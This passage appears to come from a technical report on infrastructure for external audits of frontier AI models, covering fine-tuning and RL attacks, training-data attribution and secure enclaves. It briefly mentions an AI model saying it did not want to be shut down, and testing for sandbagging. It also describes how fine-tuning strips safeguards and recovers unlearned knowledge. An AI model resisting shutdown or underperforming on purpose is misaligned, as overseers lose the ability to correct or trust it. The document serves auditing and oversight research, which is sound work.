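| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 25.6 TB, 23 nodes | 3.2 TB, 3 nodes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB, 40 nodes | 5.6 TB, 5 nodes |

(These are minimums, rounded up to whole H200 nodes, without activations or the adapter.)

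Published training runs are consistent with this arithmetic. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for NVIDIA's training software, including supervised training of Kimi K2 on 256 H100s. Those GPUs hold about 20 TB in total, enough for the 16 TB and some activations. The same software has trained all of Kimi K3 on 256 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 GPUs, each of which has more than twice the memory of an H100.

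Engineers can use fewer GPUs by reducing how much GPU memory training needs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports cutting the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from 199.5 GB per GPU to under 80 GB. The reduction came from recomputing activations instead of storing them, keeping Adam's averages at lower precision, and moving some data to the servers' main memory. If a facility moved the higher-precision copy of the weights and both of Adam's averages to main memory, a trillion-parameter model would need 4 TB of GPU memory, which fits on four nodes. Each node would then need 3 TB of main memory, and training would be slower.

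Kimi K2 trained at 924 tokens per second on each GPU, so training on 300 million tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues' attacks did, would take about 90 GPU-hours, or a little over 20 minutes on all 256 GPUs. This assumes very large batches, and an attack that updates the weights as often as theirs did would be much slower. For supervised training, the main difficulty is getting enough GPUs at once.

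LoRA is therefore the obvious starting point for a small facility. In experiments by Che and colleagues, both LoRA and full fine-tuning were especially effective at recovering unlearned knowledge. We don't know whether this holds at a trillion parameters, so a facility that finds nothing with LoRA might still find something with full fine-tuning.

### Why reinforcement learning needs more GPUs

RL is much slower than supervised training because the model has to write its own attempts instead of learning from existing text, and it often has to wait while a tool runs. Hu and colleagues used 1,464 updates, each based on 128 problems, to train a 30-billion-parameter model to use a programming tool. That required at least 187,000 attempts, each with up to ten uses of the tool.

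An RL system usually keeps two copies of the model, one in an inference server that generates attempts and one in the training software. After each update, the training software sends new weights to the server. If both copies share GPUs, generation and training have to take turns, and a single slow attempt can delay everything. Separate GPUs avoid this. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, overlapping generation and training made the run 2.4 times faster.

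The largest RL run they report used GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. Training alone took 256 GPUs, and generating the attempts took more. A single copy for generation would fill two H200 nodes at 16 bits, and their smaller runs used as many GPUs for generation as for training, so a full run at this scale probably needs between 270 and 510 GPUs. The run made only 28 updates, and its reward stayed level. It shows that the system works at this size, but not how long a successful attack would take.

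Other groups have used RL to improve reasoning in models with a trillion parameters. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes Ring-1T, which its developers call the first open-weight reasoning model of that size. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a later model and found that it learned from fewer examples than a 104-billion-parameter version. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, researchers who test attacks on small models could underestimate how easily large ones learn those skills.

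These groups all had to handle differences between the two copies. Rounding can make the inference server and the training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and in a mixture-of-experts model they may even choose different experts. Over a long run, these differences can make training collapse. Tang and colleagues corrected for them in the training formula. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) recorded which experts the server chose and made the training software use the same ones. It also reports that 8-bit training, which would save memory, closely matched 16-bit training on a 30-billion-parameter model.

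Outside testers may have little time for such tests before an open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Eleven days would be a short time to set up and run an RL attack on a model that large.

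### What a facility has to add

A facility needs training software that supports the model's exact architecture. Hu and colleagues' software supports more than 60 model families, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5. Adding another mixture-of-experts family takes roughly 700 to 1,500 lines of model code, plus a small adapter. Some other systems need separate code to convert the weights into their own format and back, and one needed about 2,200 lines to support GLM-5's unusual attention layers. Outsiders can't write this code for a model whose architecture is secret. The developer would have to supply its own training software, which it may guard as closely as the weights.

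Testers also need permission to change a copy of the weights. The facility should keep the original read-only and start each experiment from a fresh copy, so that one attack doesn't affect the next. A checkpoint from which a trillion-parameter run can resume takes about 14 TB (the weights and optimiser data, without the gradients). Ten would take 140 TB, while ten copies of a 5-billion-parameter LoRA adapter would take 100 GB, or a few times that with optimiser data.

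For RL, the facility must provide the tools the model practises with. Hacking tasks need thousands of disposable virtual machines, which staff must keep separate from the facility's own network because the training is meant to make the model better at hacking. Terminals and simulated targets can run offline, with the necessary software installed in advance.

Biology is harder to test offline because the browser contributed so much to OpenAI's result. A facility without internet access would need a large archive of web pages and papers with its own search engine, or it would risk underestimating the model. When building the archive, the facility could leave out websites with solutions to the hacking challenges, whereas OpenAI had to find and block them.

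### What to do with the altered model

A retrained closed model is more dangerous than the original if it is leaked or stolen, because it contains nearly all of the developer's secret weights but has lost its safeguards and may have learned new skills. OpenAI did not release its retrained weights and described the method only in general terms.

A facility should protect the altered model at least as strictly as the original and know where every copy is. An RL run leaves copies of the weights in the training software, the inference server, saved checkpoints and sometimes temporary files. Staff could encrypt everything from one experiment with a single key and destroy that key at the end, which would make the stored copies unreadable. They would also have to clear GPU and main memory, where the weights are unencrypted while in use unless the site runs hardware enclaves.

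LoRA makes this easier because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so staff only have to delete the adapter. But a 10 GB adapter is much easier to smuggle out than a 2 TB model. The adapter is useless without the original weights, so the danger is greatest when those weights are public or already stolen.

An altered model may be worth keeping for a while so that another team can check the result or the developer can try new safeguards on it. Before the work starts, the two sides should agree on who can approve keeping the model and when it must be destroyed. The model's answers need similar care, since a biology-trained model could write instructions too dangerous to take out of the building, and a guard would need a specialist's help to recognize them.

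### What a fine-tuning service can replace

A developer can avoid much of this by retraining the model on examples that the tester submits, so the tester needs no GPUs. This is part of the AL2 access that Charnock and colleagues describe.

Such a service is enough for many supervised attacks. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a closed model. Testers could also use a service to try to reveal sandbagging with one correct example, or to check whether harmless training weakens a safeguard. But the developer would have to turn off any filter that rejects dangerous training data. It would also see the tester's examples, which some testers, such as government agencies with classified material, might not accept.

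Testers could in principle run RL through the service if it accepts their scoring rules and can connect to their tools. They still couldn't prune or edit the weights, change activations during training, or study the retrained model's internals unless the developer added each of these options separately.

A failed attack through such a service is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the dangerous ability, or the developer may have trained it too little. A tester can partly check this by asking the service to teach the model a harmless skill of similar difficulty. If the model doesn't learn that either, the training was probably too weak to show anything about the dangerous ability.

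## Training-data analysis: open corpora and the court inspection of OpenAI's data

Researchers can reveal a dangerous skill with a fine-tuning attack, but to learn which texts taught the model that skill, they have to examine the training data. They can check whether the data contains a particular text using disks and an ordinary processor. Estimating which texts caused the model's behavior requires computing a gradient for every text considered, and for the full corpus of a leading model, that takes about as much compute as training the model again.

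### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading all 33 trillion of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training tokens would take about seven hours at 5 GB a second, so a usable search tool needs an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

Suppose the corpus is "the cat saw the dog". The sorted entries are "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog", so the two that start with "the" are next to each other. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that start with it and calculates the count from their positions. It finds each entry by repeatedly halving the section of the list left to search. With a trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps, however common the phrase is.

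The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the sorted list, and it stays on disk during a search.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this index to trace answers from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of models, back to the models' public training data. From each position in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also appears in the corpus. It keeps the longest and rarest matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool showed web pages containing those words.

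Disk speed limits how fast OLMoTrace can search. It needs about 960 disk reads for each token in the answer, and its disks can perform 80,000 reads a second.

A newer tool, *Infini-gram mini*, saves space by compressing the text and storing only some of the sorted positions, then working out the others when needed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to index 46 TB of text in 50 days on one server, and estimate that 75 servers could have done it in 19 hours. They then searched for test questions that had leaked onto the web and found up to 40% of the questions in one widely used reading test, so a high score on that test may partly reflect memorization.

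| Tool | Corpus | Index | Hardware | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 TB | One server with 128 processor cores; two days to build | Under 20 milliseconds to count a phrase |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents | About 32 TB, on 40 TB of solid-state disks | One server with 64 virtual cores and 256 GB of memory | 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 460 tokens |
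| infini-gram mini | 46 TB of text | 20 TB | One server with 128 virtual cores and 2 TiB of memory to build | Under half a second to count a short phrase; up to 25 seconds for a long one |

(The index size for OLMoTrace assumes 7 bytes per token.)

At the same rates, the fast index for 33 trillion tokens would occupy about 230 TB and take about 47 days to build on one server. If a token averages four bytes of text, the compressed index would occupy about 58 TB and take about 143 days on one server, or two weeks on ten. A facility could build either index, but it would be better for the developer to build it in advance.

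An exact search misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variable names had changed. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source, because each new name breaks the exact match.

Semantic search can find reworded text, and it was one of the two tools that helped Anthropic's auditing agents most. It uses a small model to turn each document into a vector, so that documents with similar meanings have similar vectors. The vectors for 33 trillion tokens would take up about 35 TB, assuming documents as long as OLMo's and 768 numbers per vector, as in one model that Google researchers tested. Computing them would take roughly 3,700 H100-hours, even with a model of only 100 million parameters, so this is also best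 done before the data reaches the facility.

Neither kind of search can show what caused a model's answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a document OLMoTrace retrieves may have had no effect on that answer.

### Estimating which texts caused a behaviour

The direct way to test whether a text caused a behaviour is to train the model again without it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula:

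I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, θ is the model's weights, and f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on that example. The minus sign is there because training on the example moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. ∇f(θ) measures how much a small change in each weight affects f. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move in each direction. The result estimates how f would change if the example counted slightly more in training. Dividing it by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy.

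The Hessian of a trillion-parameter model would have 10²⁴ entries, so nobody computes it. Grosse and colleagues made four simplifications:

1. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and added a small constant along its diagonal. The formula then works even if training stopped before the weights settled.
2. They treated the layers as independent of one another.
3. Within each layer, they used a method called EK-FAC, which builds an approximation from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.
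4. They ignored the attention weights and used only those of the feed-forward networks.

One weight matrix in an expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 22 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have about 480 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have 61 million entries in total.

With these simplifications, combining the Hessian with the gradient of the answer takes little compute. But the researcher still needs the gradient of every candidate text, and Grosse and colleagues note that computing these for a whole corpus would take as much compute as the original training. They tried using a keyword search to select 10,000 candidates, which misses any influential text that shares few words with the answer. They also tried compressing the gradients of many answers so that they could hold them all in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them at once.

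They applied this to models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record for influence functions was 300 million. In one test, an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". They concluded that this kind of role-playing comes from imitating similar text rather than from sophisticated planning. Researchers can't tell which it is by reading the answers alone. But they searched only a fraction of the corpus and may have missed more influential texts.

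### The largest demonstrations so far

Storing a model's training gradients would let a researcher reuse them for many questions instead of recomputing them each time. But a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) gives its size as 16 GB per example for a model with 8 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2 TB per example.

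*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a Google DeepMind method that first scales each number in a gradient using the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, so that a few unusually large values don't dominate. It then shrinks the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Finally, it corrects for the Hessian and scales every gradient to the same length.

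TrackStar has been used to search all 160 billion tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. The stored gradients took up 87 TB. Computing them would take about 4,300 H100-hours at half of peak speed, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search on a set of facts, and the results show why finding text that states a fact is a different task from estimating which text influences a model's answer. The keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact. But one step of training on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the model's answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for a passage chosen by keyword search. Some influential passages only made an answer more familiar, for example by mentioning the right city in another context.

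In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) use a larger model and much less data. They indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model. LoRIF shrinks the gradient of each weight matrix to a smaller matrix and stores only two vectors whose product approximates that smaller matrix. The index took 0.36 or 1.4 TB, depending on the setting, and running 1,000 queries on the larger index took 14 minutes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a simplified version of LoRIF to trace a decline in a model's safety back to its training data.

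In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present a free library from EleutherAI that includes TrackStar, EK-FAC and several other methods. The library can store gradients for reuse, or compare each one with a fixed set of questions and then discard it. The second option needs little disk space, however large the corpus is. They timed the library on models of up to 12 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens and up to 16 A100 GPUs.

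| Project | Largest model | Data covered | Stored gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | A fraction of the training corpus | None kept for the training data |
| Chang and colleagues (TrackStar) | 8 billion | All 160 billion training tokens | 87 TB |
| Li and colleagues (LoRIF) | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 0.36 to 1.4 TB |
| Quirke and colleagues (Bergson speed test) | 12 billion | 10 million tokens | Depends on the method |

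DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many parameters as the TrackStar model and about 200 times as much training data. It uses only 49 billion parameters per token, but computing gradients for its whole corpus would still take about 5.4 million H100-hours. That is 26 years on the three H200 nodes that hold its 16-bit weights, or about $13 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. With 65,536 numbers per passage, as in TrackStar, the index would take about 18 PB. That is probably too few numbers per passage for good results, because accuracy was still improving with more numbers when Chang and colleagues ran out of memory for their 8-billion-parameter model.

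Mixture-of-experts models also need much more storage with methods like LoRIF, which store data for each weight matrix. V4-Pro's experts contain about 70,000 matrices. At the more compact of the two settings for Apertus, each example would take up to 5.6 MB instead of 94 KB, so 3.8 million fine-tuning examples could fill 21 TB. The full corpus could need around 130 PB unless researchers pooled or skipped some experts. EK-FAC, which stores about 3.8 numbers per expert weight, would take 12 TB at 16 bits before researchers computed any training gradients.

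Fine-tuning data is a more realistic target. If 3.8 million examples average 1,000 tokens each, computing their gradients would take about 620 H100-hours, or a little over a day on three nodes. Researchers could also search the full corpus, then compute gradients for only the best 10,000 matches, which would take two or three GPU-hours of arithmetic. This approach has the same blind spot as the keyword shortcut, although semantic search would reduce it.

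### Whether the estimates are reliable

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

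The usual way to check an estimate is to retrain a small model many times with different parts of the data missing, then measure how well the method's predictions correlate with the results. A perfect method would have a correlation of 1. Quirke and colleagues ran this check with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
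| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model only | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model only, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

So the objection is right about the methods that need little enough compute to run on large models. But the first row suggests that the idea is sound, at least for small changes to the data. *MAGIC* (2025) reports nearly perfect predictions when 1% of the examples are missing and somewhat worse predictions when 20% are. However, MAGIC has to repeat the training run and work backwards through all of it, which is possible for a short fine-tuning run but not for a trillion-parameter model's main training.

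Methods can also fail when the number of candidates grows. In a test with 300 candidate sentences per fact, an older method, TRAK, scored 0.401 out of 1 for how high it ranked a sentence stating the fact. When Chang and colleagues gave it 19.6 million candidates, its score fell to 0.001. TrackStar scored 0.365 on the same large set, so this failure isn't inevitable, but a good result on a small benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work on a full corpus.

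Redundant data causes a different problem. If a thousand documents explain how to make a toxin, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though together they taught the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) names this as a weakness of influence functions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used made-up facts, which a model could have learned only from the documents that stated them, to confirm that redundancy lowers accuracy. Two training runs on the same data can also give different estimates by chance. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists its reliance on a single run as a limitation, and a facility would have only one run of a frontier-scale model to study.

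An imperfect ranking can still be useful. Quirke and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that O'Brien's team had trained without hazardous biology and fine-tuned it on text that included such material. They then used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to its biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. They also cite work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly. That work traced the misalignment to particular examples. Removing those examples reduced the misbehaviour about as much as a leading classifier for harmful text did, and sometimes more.

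Researchers can therefore use attribution to choose which texts to inspect, but they should test any causal claim by retraining. A facility can repeat a fine-tuning stage but not the main training run, so search is more dependable for the full corpus. No method is best for every task. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the ranking of methods changed with the task.

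### The court inspection of OpenAI's data

OLMo's developers publish their training data, but the developers of leading closed models do not. The best-known outside inspection of a closed model's training data took place after The New York Times and the Daily News sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles without permission. To prove this, the newspapers' lawyers had to find the articles in the training data.

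OpenAI gave the publishers' legal teams two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on someone else's hardware. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024) reports that the teams spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data from 1 November 2024. They had their own programs and results on the machines, according to a letter from the Times's lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*.

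On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or the file names. The publishers said that without these, they couldn't use the recovered files to show where OpenAI had used their articles in its models, and that they would have to redo the work.

Accounts differ on how much work the publishers lost. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* refers to weeks of work, while Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reports a week's worth of search results. The shorter figure fits better with a search that began on 1 November. Karpan also reports that the publishers' lawyers described the erasure as accidental.

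OpenAI disputed that it had ruined the results. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024), the two sides argued over whether the evidence was gone or only in a different format that let the publishers run their searches again. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024) reports that in early December they still disagreed about whether the incident had obstructed the inspection.

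A later dispute in the case concerned ChatGPT users' conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs (2)* describes OpenAI's resistance to handing over a random sample of them with personal details removed. OpenAI had proposed searching only for conversations relevant to the claims, and the company says the Times rejected this. A targeted search protects users' privacy, but whoever defines the target decides what the other side can discover. The litigation was still going on in October 2026, according to the list of filings in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

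The inspection shows that outsiders can search a leading developer's training data without taking a copy away, but that they depend heavily on whoever runs the machines. OpenAI's engineers could change a machine that held the other side's work, and that work could be lost without any bad intent. A facility could prevent such losses fairly cheaply by saving inspectors' programs and results daily to an encrypted disk that stays on site and that only the inspectors can unlock. Staff should also need the inspectors' agreement before changing a machine in use.

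Keeping the searches secret is harder, because an owner who administers the search machine can probably see each query, and the queries reveal what the inspectors suspect. In a safety audit, a developer could use them to prepare an explanation or fix only the problems that the auditors were about to find. An independent operator could run the machines instead, or the facility could keep the search logs where the developer can't read them.

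Inspectors also need a way to check that the data they are given is the data the model was trained on. A developer could record a cryptographic hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each data file during training, so that inspectors can later confirm that nobody has changed the files. The hashes would not reveal files that the developer left out of the record. Inspectors could look for omissions by getting the model to recite long, unusual passages and searching the data for them. If many are missing, the data is probably incomplete.

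Lawyers looking for every copy of many articles have a much larger task than an auditor checking for a few dangerous topics, so the 150 hours are a poor estimate for a safety audit. But a ready-made index would help with both tasks.

### What the developer has to bring

Training-data search and attribution both require more access than AL3, the highest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The sizes below are estimates for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens.

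| Task | What to bring | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Find exact text | An index of the corpus | 58 TB compressed, or 230 TB for faster searches |
| Find text by meaning | One vector per document and the model that made the vectors | 35 TB |
| Find out where a text came from and how training used it | File names, sources, dates, filtering records, and how often each document appeared | A few TB |
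| Estimate the effect of fine-tuning data | The examples, the 16-bit weights and the loss function | 3.2 TB for the weights; up to 21 TB for stored gradients |
| Improve those estimates with SOURCE | Several checkpoints from the training run | 3.2 TB each |
| Use the optimiser's data, as TrackStar does | The running averages of squared gradients | Up to 6.4 TB |
| Repeat a stage of training | The training code, the order of the data, the random seeds and a checkpoint that includes optimiser data | 22 TB for each checkpoint |

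If the developer brought only the index to the facility, and not the original corpus, the text still wouldn't be secret. The fast index contains every token, and software can rebuild the documents from the compressed one. A facility should therefore protect an index, and any personal data or dangerous material in it, as carefully as the corpus.

Checkpoints and training records need the most advance planning. A developer that keeps its training data can index it years later. But it can't recreate a deleted checkpoint without repeating the training up to that point, and it may not be able to reconstruct the order of the data. For outside researchers to study how a model came to behave as it does, the developer has to decide before training begins what to save.

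## Hardware enclaves: the Gemini double-blind test and the GLM-5.1 demonstration

OpenAI ran the machines on which the newspapers' lawyers searched its training data, so its engineers could erase the lawyers' work and could probably watch it too. A hardware enclave is designed to protect people who use a machine they don't control. Whoever runs the machine can still switch it off, but in principle can't read its memory or secretly change its program. Google DeepMind has used an enclave to test a closed Gemini model on secret questions. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has used one to study the activations of an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Neither trial gave outsiders access to the internals of a closed model.

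### What an enclave encrypts

An ordinary server can encrypt data on its disks and on the network, but a running program needs its data unencrypted in memory, where the operator can copy it. In an enclave, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only to compute with it, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that no software, including the operator's, can read this key, so someone who inspected the memory chips would find only scrambled data.

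A large model also needs GPUs, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that works with the processor's enclave. Verma and Drean (2026), who work at Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting, describe what this mode protects in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* The mode encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, while the GPU's own memory and arithmetic units handle unencrypted data at nearly full speed. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs, but the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, does not.

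An enclave also blocks ordinary debugging. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference lists breakpoints, traces and counters among the features an enclave disables so that nobody can monitor or alter the run. White-box research consists largely of monitoring and altering runs, so the researchers' tools have to be part of the software inside the enclave.

### How attestation works

Encryption doesn't help an evaluator if the program inside the enclave copies the test questions to the developer. The evaluator needs to know which program is running before sending anything, and attestation provides this in four steps:

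1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over to it, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The chip signs a report of these hashes. The report also contains a random number from the user, which proves that it is fresh, and a new public key from the enclave, which ensures that the user's encrypted connection leads to this enclave and no other machine.
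4. The user checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends data only if they all match.

A user can't tell from a hash alone what the software does. The user also needs source code to read and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Users can rebuild the software themselves or rely on someone who has. Even one honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can expose a substituted program.

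Attestation can also connect a test result to a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes a public, signed record of the result and the hashes of the model and the test. A user could later check that the model they are using is the one the auditors tested. The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CPUs at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. It therefore shows that the procedure works, but not that it is practical for large models.

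### Whom the parties still have to trust

Both parties have to trust the chip maker, which holds the keys used to authenticate its chips and supplies firmware that outsiders can't rebuild. Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator can't target one customer with a special version. In their view, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. This is much better than relying on the operator's word, but it depends on the hardware having no flaw that the operator could exploit alone.

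The parties also have to trust the software they approved. If it allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed its report. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) adds that attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. Attestation also gives users no protection if their software doesn't check the report. The security firm Cure53 (2026) audited ExpressAI, a commercial AI service that uses enclaves, and found no verification of the attestation or of the chip's signature.

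An evaluation is harder than ordinary cloud computing because two parties have secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both millionaires read a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances. The program outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down.

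This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But a developer may want to hide its inference code, which reveals how the model is built, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. These parts may use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays, and none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. Software checks this and the enclave attests to the check, so each side can approve code it hasn't fully read.

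### The 2024 pilot: GPT-2 and five rows of data

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the two-party procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

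Each organisation put its real file and a fake version in the same format on its own server. A researcher used the fakes to write the test, and both organisations read and approved the code. Their servers then sent the real files over encrypted connections to an enclave with one H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the other nearly 27 minutes preparing the computation and agreeing to it. (Another account, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), says only that running the evaluation took under two hours.) The review would presumably take much longer if real secrets were involved,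 since neither side risked anything by approving this code.

In the pilot, the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest nnsight as a possible way to hide it, because nnsight lets a researcher write an experiment on a computer that doesn't hold the model.

### The 2026 test of Gemini

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models, in which both sides had real secrets. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, supplied questions that no model had ever processed, covering hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

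Test questions that leak into a model's training data can inflate its score. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Evaluators of closed models have so far relied mostly on contracts and on promises not to log their questions.

AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits, ran the MLCommons questions. Its founding framework was *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Miles Brundage leads the institute, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). MINT Research also notes that an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, so demand for secure access is likely to grow.

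The enclave ran on a machine with one 80 GB H100 in Google's cloud. The model's weights presumably fit in that memory. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs more than ten times as much. The general design returns only aggregate scores to the evaluator, but in this test AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. They didn't see any activations, gradients or weights, so their access was black-box, though the test protected the questions unusually well.

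Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, because the set-up departed from the ideal in three ways:

- Google's engineers couldn't easily rewrite all of Gemini's proprietary code as open-source operations, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against an agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
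- Outsiders can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google at several points, although the enclave made accidental leaks much less likely. An independent verification service and a different cloud provider would remove some of this dependence. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, report these limits and list the security improvements as future work. They also say that legal agreements and code review now limit such tests more than computing speed does.

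### GLM-5.1: reading activations in an enclave

In the trial most relevant to white-box research, Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens, the UK institute's tool for reading and steering activations, on GLM-5.1 inside one of Tinfoil's enclaves. The model was not secret, and the enclave's eight H200s were enough to hold it at 8 bits. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), also at Tinfoil, describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*.

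The enclave made this work 33 to 38% slower. Ordinary text generation usually slows by only 5 to 7%, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. Most of the difference comes from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU.

To produce one token, the CPU has to start hundreds or thousands of small GPU operations, called kernel launches. vLLM normally records this sequence as a CUDA graph and replays it with a single instruction per token. vLLM-Lens has to turn CUDA graphs off because its hooks don't run during a replay, so the CPU launches each operation separately.

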